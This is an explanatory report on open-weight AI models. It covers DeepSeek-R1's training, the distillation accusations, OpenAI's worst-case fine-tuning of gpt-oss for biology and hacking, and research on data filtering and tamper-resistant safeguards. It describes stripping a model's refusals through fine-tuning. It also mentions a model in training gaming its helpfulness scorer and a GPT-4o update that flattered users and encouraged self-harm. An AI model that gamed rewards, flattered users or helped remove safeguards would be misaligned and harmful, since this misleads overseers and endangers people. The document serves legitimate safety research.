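James Landay directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he calls releasing weights without data "open distribution", because users can run the model but cannot see how its developer built it.

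### Who owns the computers

Lee and colleagues cite David Widder and others, who argue that even the most open releases do not democratize AI research, because developing such models takes a data centre. Someone with all of OLMo's files but no large cluster can study how the model was trained and test it, but cannot repeat the training. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open models are unlikely to weaken the few companies that dominate chips and computing.

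This argument is strong about who can develop large models but weaker about who can use and adapt them. Dettmers and colleagues needed only one graphics card to adapt a model that Meta had trained on thousands. Björkegren cites two studies which found that open-weight models cost users 70% to 90% less than closed models of similar ability, partly because any company with suitable computers can offer them. Open weights therefore reduce a developer's power over its customers, but developing the next generation of models still depends on those who can pay for it.

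### The cost of a fully open model

Ai2's first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to

1,024 × 56 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million.

This leaves out most of the research that came first. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) says that in some cases 82% of the computing in a training effort goes into exploratory work. If the same share applied here, the total would be about $15 million, excluding salaries.

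Two other fully open projects relied on public supercomputers. BLOOM, released in 2022, was the work of more than a thousand volunteer researchers, and French research bodies provided computing worth an estimated €3 million. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. A common rule of thumb makes it possible to compare the computing behind these models:

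arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25%. Bloomberg's researchers measured BLOOM's score in 2023, and Ai2 measured the others.

| Model | Paid for by | Weights | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | French public bodies | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 39% |
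| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 70% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | Ai2 | 32 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 86% |
| Qwen 3 (open weights only) | Alibaba | 32 billion | about 7 × 10^24 | 89% |

BLOOM did poorly partly because it was trained on too little text, about two tokens for each of its weights, compared with about 180 for Olmo 3. Developers learned only around the time of BLOOM's release that training smaller models on more text makes better use of the same computing power.

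Apertus used almost six times as much computing as Olmo and still scored lower, but it had other aims. Its developers covered more than a thousand languages and left out websites that had asked AI companies not to use their text, while the tests in Ai2's comparison are mostly in English. Unlike Apertus, Olmo 3.1 Think also reasons at length before it answers. On a set of hard competition problems in mathematics, Olmo scored 78% and Apertus 0.1%, a gap that reflects this difference more than public funding. Comparing Olmo with Qwen 3 is fairer because both reason before answering, and it shows that in 2025 a nonprofit could come close to a good company model of the same size. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these.

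### The case for public money

The largest American grant for fully open models went to Ai2, which received $152 million in 2025, $77 million of it from the chipmaker Nvidia and the rest from the US National Science Foundation. The project's new computers began running in May 2026. The grant funds one team whose results everyone can use. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme that began in 2024, instead gives many researchers time on computers that government agencies and companies provide. That suits experiments on existing models, but each share of computing time is too small to train a new large model unless the recipients work together.

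Fully open models fit Arrow's argument for public funding well. Ai2 pays for the exploratory work, and other laboratories can learn from its failed experiments without repeating them, but those laboratories have no reason to help pay. Tan and colleagues think governments should also pay to run and improve open models. To the objection that governments manage technology badly, they reply with successes such as GPS and the physics laboratory CERN. These examples show that public projects can work, but not that a public AI service would keep up with companies that release new models every few months. Tan and colleagues also admit that cheap public computing would benefit Meta and other companies whose models people would run on it.

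The computer scientist Andy Konwinski has called for a "research commons", in which universities, companies and governments would together give researchers access to leading models and large computers. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he says that training a new leading model costs billions of dollars and concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories. He hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the laboratories overlook. That may happen, but some abilities appear only in the largest models, and a commons with a hundredth of the money could not train models large enough to study them.

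Relying on companies to fill the gap is also difficult. Nvidia sells the processors that Ai2 uses, so it gains when more people train models, and its support may last only as long as it benefits. Other gifts pay for useful open research, but on subjects the donor chooses. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is giving the institute about $5 million and $1.8 million in computing credits to develop a climate model.

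### Meta's position in 2026

The most popular open models have come from companies, which can change their policies on openness. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were also releasing strong open-weight models, so users no longer depended on Meta alone.

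In the summer of 2026, Meta joined Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies in an open letter warning the US government against "premature restrictions" on open weights, according to Stanford HAI. The letter does not oblige Meta to release its own best models. People who already have Llama can keep using their copies whatever Meta decides, but they have no right to the next version and cannot train one like it without the data and code.

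## DeepSeek-R1: a Chinese lab publishes its method and its weights

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many Chinese laboratories began by adapting Meta's Llama or copying its design, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called R1. It did about as well on competition mathematics as o1, OpenAI's leading model for such problems, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company in US history, as investors realized how much DeepSeek had achieved with limited hardware.

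### What DeepSeek released and kept back

DeepSeek described its training method in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), and published the weights of eight models: R1, an experimental version called R1-Zero, and six smaller ones. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell them. DeepSeek also published code for running the models, along with a few samples of its data.

DeepSeek did not release the training data or training code, so R1 is open-weight but not fully open. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives the company no points on its first ten questions about data. DeepSeek did not say, for example, who licensed text to it, what its web crawler is called or how it pays the people who label data. It did explain which of its models had generated artificial training examples.

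### Learning from sixteen attempts

OpenAI had shown with o1 in September 2024 that a model solves more hard problems if it learns to reason at length before answering, but had not published its training method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain how DeepSeek trained such a model. They started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that could continue a text but had no training in following instructions. The usual next step was to train the model on solutions written by people. They skipped this step for R1-Zero because they suspected that imitating people would stop the model from finding better ways to reason.

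Instead they used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. A program gives an attempt one point if the final answer is right and none if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. There is another reward for laying out the answer correctly, but nothing judges the reasoning itself. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the rest of its group, called its advantage:

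advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are right, and ignore the reward for layout. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages are

(1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each right attempt, and

(0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one.

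The training program adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the 16 attempts had been right, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds on its own. DeepSeek's early trials with much smaller models made no meaningful progress on competition problems.

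Two other terms in the full formula keep the training stable. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of an attempt, and the other penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy every 400 steps.

The standard method, proximal policy optimization, uses a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult because the model being trained may change approach halfway through an answer. DeepSeek used the group's average reward instead. In the supplement by Guo and colleagues (2025), the older method performed nearly as well as the new one after careful tuning, so the new method's main advantage was that it needed fewer computing resources.

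R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with an average of 37.8% for human competitors. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

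Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out that this kind of training suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, better than matters of taste. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not reliably grade them. When DeepSeek used another model to score answers for helpfulness, the model in training learned to write answers that the scorer rated highly, and its scores kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

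R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. It then fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions from the previous stage, and finished with more reinforcement learning. It used the helpfulness scores only in the last 400 steps, to limit the damage.

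R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, but o1 led on graduate-level science questions, 75.7% to 71.5%. DeepSeek had searched its training text for test questions and removed matches, though it admits reworded copies may remain. The 2025 AIME is better evidence because it took place after training. R1 solved 75% of those problems and o1 solved 80%.

### Borrowing in both directions

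DeepSeek drew on published work from the United States and China. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and OpenAI had published proximal policy optimization in 2017. DeepSeek had published the group-relative method in 2024. It used vLLM, free software that began at Berkeley, to generate millions of attempts quickly. Four of its six smaller models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other two are fine-tuned versions of Llama. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, wrongly says that R1 itself was built on Qwen and Llama.

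Others soon repeated parts of the work. Within a week, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley announced TinyZero, a small Qwen model that had learned to solve number puzzles in a similar way for less than $30 of computing. Later that January, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, began Open R1, a project to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released. In February it published 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions that R1 had written.

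In March, Zichen Liu and colleagues published a critique, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argued that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. They also found that the way laboratories applied the method biased models toward longer wrong answers, so longer answers need not mean better reasoning. V3-Base sometimes re-examined its work before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training strengthened a behavior the model had learned from its data.

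Liu's team could test this because DeepSeek had published the base model's weights along with the formula. Small replications show that the method can work, but they do not confirm every explanation of why, since some open-weight models improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness.

DeepSeek also described two approaches that failed. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but steps are hard to define and grade. It also tried a search method like the one used by the Go program AlphaGo, but generating text involves far more possible choices than playing a board game.

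### What referees added

*Nature* published a revised version of the paper on 17 September 2025. R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added technical details and more information about its training data and safety. In the supplement, DeepSeek warns that R1's first-person reasoning reflects the lab's choice of examples and may lead users to trust the model too much.

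Guo and colleagues rate R1 about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when a separate filter checks its conversations. As with other open-weight models, people who download R1 can avoid both the model's own safeguards and the filter.

The referees did not get DeepSeek to release the data. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, published on Springer Nature Communities, a critic of the study asks what standards journals should use to judge large models that they publish as scientific achievements. R1 only moderately meets the usual standard of repeatability, because other researchers can test the method and the finished model but cannot repeat the original training.

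The supplement also gave the cost of R1 for the first time. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, it was

147,000 hours × $2 = $294,000.

This widely reported figure covers only the final training of R1-Zero and R1 and the preparation of examples. Making the base model had cost about $6 million, some 20 times as much. Neither figure includes salaries or the experiments with smaller models. R1 showed that a laboratory with a strong base model can teach it to reason quite cheaply, but it did not show that a laboratory can build a leading model from scratch for $300,000.

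### How far Chinese models have spread

Nobody can count all the copies of an open-weight model, because people run them on their own machines and pass them on. Most of the available measures come from Hugging Face.

| Measure | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1%, American developers 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
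| Most downloaded family of language models | September 2025 | Qwen, which overtook Llama | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Downloads of R1 | By September 2025 | 10.9 million | Scientific American |
| Share of new modified models that had a Chinese base | September 2025 | 63% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Modified versions of Qwen | By March 2026 | More than 100,000 | Luong |

China led narrowly in downloads but had a large share of new modified models. That share is a better indicator of what developers currently prefer, since downloads include older models that existing software still fetches. Both measures are rough, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, and a student may upload ten modified versions that nobody uses.

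These figures also leave out closed models. Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, allow a broader comparison. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13% of OpenRouter's traffic on average over the previous year and nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, so the share among ordinary users is probably much lower.

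Some large organizations have also adopted Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for its main language model, and at least 72 local governments in China had installed versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many American companies use Chinese models too. These models are often not the best available, but they are cheap, adaptable and good enough.

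### Why companies give models away

One explanation for this openness is the shortage of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful processors to China. Luong cites an estimate that four American companies made at least $350 billion in capital investments in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China was $98 billion. A laboratory with few processors can't serve millions of users itself, but people who download its model can run it on their own processors. The shortage also encouraged efficient designs. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so it needs much less computing power than its size suggests.

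A free model can also attract customers for a company's other products. Alibaba rents out computers, so it can profit when a company adopts Qwen and needs somewhere to run it. This explains Alibaba's policy better than DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek has no large cloud business. Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether any of these strategies will be profitable in the long run.

Researchers at Chinese laboratories also said that open releases bring credibility in the worldwide AI community. This resembles the exchange of control for recognition that Merton described. A little-known company has more to gain from such credibility than a famous one.

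Open weights can hurt competitors by pushing down prices. According to Luong, in January 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored the same on a combined index of benchmarks. Competition between the companies that offer an open model pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A closed developer then finds it harder to charge enough to pay for its research. But the same competition also limits what the open model's developer can earn.

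The Chinese government has promoted open-source technology since its 2017 AI plan. It has encouraged universities to count open-source work when they assess researchers, and it presents free models abroad as an alternative to American restrictions. Some provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Yet DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous, and the premier invited its founder to a meeting only after V3 had attracted attention. The government's support for openness may not last, since Beijing could decide that powerful open models are dangerous and restrict them.

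Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, kept its best models closed for years under the same national policy as DeepSeek. Its chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models. The company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models only in June 2025, after competitors had released strong models under permissive licences. This timing suggests that competition influenced Baidu's decision more than government policy did.

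### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek openly did this when it fine-tuned the six smaller models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while the same base model scored 47.0% when trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer that can collect a better model's answers therefore gets much of the benefit of someone else's research without paying for it. This is Arrow's problem again, because selling access to a model also gives buyers a way to copy some of what it can do.

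In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it published no details. OpenAI's terms of use forbid distilling its models to build competing products. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in late 2024.

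Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The accusation concerns Claude and does not show how DeepSeek trained R1.

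DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, the company says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have learned from those models indirectly, as any model trained on the recent web could.

Some independent evidence supports this account. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of its reasoning, so they could not copy it in full. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a Qwen model released in August 2024, before o1. That model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 7.9%. This shows that a model can improve a great deal without examples from o1, although its score was far below R1's.

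Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples, but thought other labs' replications showed that it didn't need them. Only the training data could settle the question, and DeepSeek has not released it.

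Many researchers regard distillation as an ordinary technique. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google popularized it in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. American academics trained the model Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Critics add that OpenAI and its competitors have little right to complain, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission.

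The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not answer the complaint about fake accounts. R1's licence expressly allows distillation, so Open R1 did nothing wrong by publishing R1's solutions. A company that disguises its identity to get around a supplier's terms is doing something different, even if it then trains its model in the same way. If its account is right, Anthropic has a legitimate grievance about access to its service, but that is no reason to treat every distilled model as stolen.

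### American and European open models

Western companies also release open-weight models, but Chinese laboratories made most of the top-ranked ones on Chatbot Arena at the end of 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues report that on 4 December, 22 open-weight models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The only other non-Chinese open model in the top 25 was Mistral Large 3, from France.

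Private testing can distort the Arena's scores, so the exact order is uncertain. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks, also showed Chinese models catching up with American ones. According to Luong, the best closed American models were still slightly ahead by most measures in March 2026.

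## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before releasing weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the best American open-weight model in the Arena's December 2025 ranking, and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and the larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. In an unusual safety study before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as they feared an attacker would, and measured the result.

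### What a test of the released model misses

Developers usually test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. This is reasonable for a closed model, because the public can use only that version, behind the company's filters. But an attacker can train an open-weight model further, so the test measures only the behavior they start from. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, reports that the model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%, so the original score had not measured what the model knew.

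*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI dealt with a faulty update to GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

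Honest users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less often. An attacker needs little skill once a capable team has published a modified version that anyone can run. Casper and colleagues report that developers have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

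### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a threshold called "High" for ability in several areas, including biology, hacking and improving AI itself. A model reaches the biology threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far below that threshold and that a little more training would not change this.

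They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software, specialized data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's own training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. At $2 an hour, the price that DeepSeek assumed for R1, that is

2.1 million × $2 = $4.2 million.

The imagined attacker could therefore spend about as much as the original training run cost, although that figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. A worst-case test should assume an attacker with this much money, even though few criminals have it, because one well-funded group could share its version with everyone else.

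The researchers made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused harmful requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They published only a general description of the procedure and did not release these models.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. They also tested three open-weight models from China: an updated DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The comparison with o3 helped to show whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms, and the comparison with the other three showed its marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add to that of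 existing open-weight models.

### The results in biology and hacking

The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | About the same as all three |
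| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Lower | Slightly better than R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Lower | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model was strong on theory but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. That is reassuring, because such troubleshooting is much of what makes laboratory work difficult. But OpenAI's threshold concerns help for novices, who might benefit from advice that is worse than an expert's. The tests do not measure that benefit directly. Most of them also use harmless questions that require similar skills, because a realistic test of building a weapon would itself be dangerous.

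Compared with o3, the fine-tuned model was one point better on the multiple-choice test and worse on the other three. The study used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's model card, which covers the final version, o3 comes first on the multiple-choice test too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser.

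The extra training made less difference to hacking. OpenAI gave the model competition exercises in which it had to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden piece of text. Training on 264 easier exercises raised its score on professional-level exercises slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and the model remained about three points behind o3. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on whole computer networks without help. Most failures came from mistakes that had little to do with knowledge of security, such as misjudging how long commands would take or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

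Attackers can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Somebody searching a private copy of a program for flaws might manage that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

### The release decision and the rising baseline

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach the High level in either field. The company also concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. Both findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

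The second finding depended on when other companies released their models. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1, and SecureBio's tests generally put the fine-tuned gpt-oss ahead. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with gpt-oss. Because these releases came before that of gpt-oss, they lowered its marginal risk while the study was under way.

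An example with invented numbers shows where this can lead. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of some dangerous ability, that 70 is the level at which experts expect serious harm, and that each new release beats the last by three points. After seven releases, the score is

50 + 7 × 3 = 71.

Developers could each truthfully say that their model added little risk, even if their releases together had raised it to an unacceptable level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI did so by comparing gpt-oss with its threshold for High capability, so how well this protects against many small increases depends on where that threshold is set.

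The study may also have underestimated the worst case for both the Chinese models and gpt-oss. The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so those models' worst case is probably worse than their scores suggest. That makes the finding of a small marginal risk more credible. But the training data for gpt-oss was limited, and a determined attacker might build better tools around it, so its worst case could be worse too. That makes the finding that it stays below High less certain.

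### What outside reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review an early draft of the study. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. In response, it added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and created the test that uses unpublished procedures. The test was an improvement because a model cannot have seen the answers online.

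METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and described the review afterwards. Its main remaining complaint is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High. The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so its classification could depend heavily on the fourth, which asks about published laboratory procedures. OpenAI replied that it judges holistically and sets internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to the threshold, or whether OpenAI would apply it as strictly to a model it was keener to release.

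METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to the confidential draft. The review was also narrow, because recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model at all. It also did not consider what might happen if, for example, a biology company retrained gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and published the new weights, which others could then misuse.

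The comparison with o3 soon became dated. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Open-weight models typically follow the best closed ones within months, and in August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with advanced hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open-weight models would reach High if abilities kept growing at a similar pace. A worst-case test can show that such a model shouldn't be released, but making it safe to release requires safeguards that survive further training.

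### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but largely leaves intact what it learned earlier. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights. The team came from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

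They built a filter to remove biology text that could help with weapons as well as medicine. A program first searched each document for a list of technical terms and accepted the roughly 92% that contained few or none. In the full version, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples then classified the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the language model and discarded every document the word search had caught, including a lot of harmless science.

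The team trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics and about as well on everything else. The team then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about those topics, across 10,000 steps. They were still substantially resistant to learning the material, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

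That is a large improvement, but the attack was small compared with the original training on 550 billion tokens:

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05%.

Casper and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, note that even thousands of steps might cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Finding enough suitable text may be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle it is.

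Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts into the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions with them. A model with a search tool could look up the same facts. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who combined supplied facts with further training. A model that knows nothing about a subject may still, like a person, be worse at finding and understanding the right documents, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

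OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, because a model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but they show that a developer's claim to have "filtered the data" means little without details. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less text, need stricter filters than those O'Brien and colleagues tested.

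Evo 2 is a harder case for filtering because biology is its whole purpose. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, and its partners released the model in 2025. It was trained on DNA sequences instead of text, and it can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and they reported that it did poorly on such viruses as a result. Boyi Wei and colleagues (2025) found that further training quickly restored some of the missing ability. They also found that the original model already contained some useful information about the excluded viruses, which it may have picked up from related sequences that remained in the data.

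Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to give more lasting protection than filtering out a narrow topic. This is a problem for a model like Evo 2, since biologists would have no use for a version without biological knowledge. Filtering out hacking knowledge is similarly difficult, because breaking into a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

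### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other researchers accept that a model will learn dangerous things and try to make its safeguards harder to undo. Some methods expose the model to simulated tampering during training to make it more resistant. "Unlearning" methods try to erase knowledge the model already has. Developers often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack the same models. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

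Part of the problem is that developers test their defences against the attacks they had in mind, and a model that resists one kind of change may be vulnerable to another. Erasing knowledge from a trained model is also difficult. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, which would explain why so little training brings it back. Developers could also teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, but the falsehoods may not carry over to differently worded questions, or they may spread to harmless subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues had trouble making the approach work at scale.

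*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July 2026 by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, presents a newer method that aims to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model during its initial training. A developer could then withhold the part that deals with dangerous biology, publish the rest and give the complete model to vetted scientists. Doing this with data filtering would require training two models. The framework describes the method as demonstrated only at small scale so far.

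Even if withholding a module works in large models, it has the same limits that O'Brien and colleagues found with filtering. A user can still supply missing facts in the prompt, and an attacker can try to train the withheld knowledge back into the published part. Withholding will also be less effective if the published part learned much about the subject, the same problem that undermined the exclusion of viruses from Evo 2.

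### What developers report

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. For six families, it mentioned selecting training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported a test of what people could do by tampering with the model. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing modified copies. Developers may have done some of these things without reporting them, but if so, nobody else can learn from their results.

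The paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems. Several concern measurement. Researchers have no standard set of tampering tests and do not know which few attacks would reveal most of a model's weaknesses. Without a standard set, a developer can choose attacks that its safeguards happen to withstand. Other problems concern the stages between closed and open release. For example, a company could let users run part of a model on their own machines and keep the rest on its servers. But the constant communication between the two parts slows the model down, and users might reconstruct the missing part.

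Tracing copies after release is difficult too. Researchers can hide an identifying pattern (a watermark) in a model's weights, or compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. These methods could help investigators identify which model a criminal used. However, common modifications can erase watermarks, and comparing every model on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of checks.

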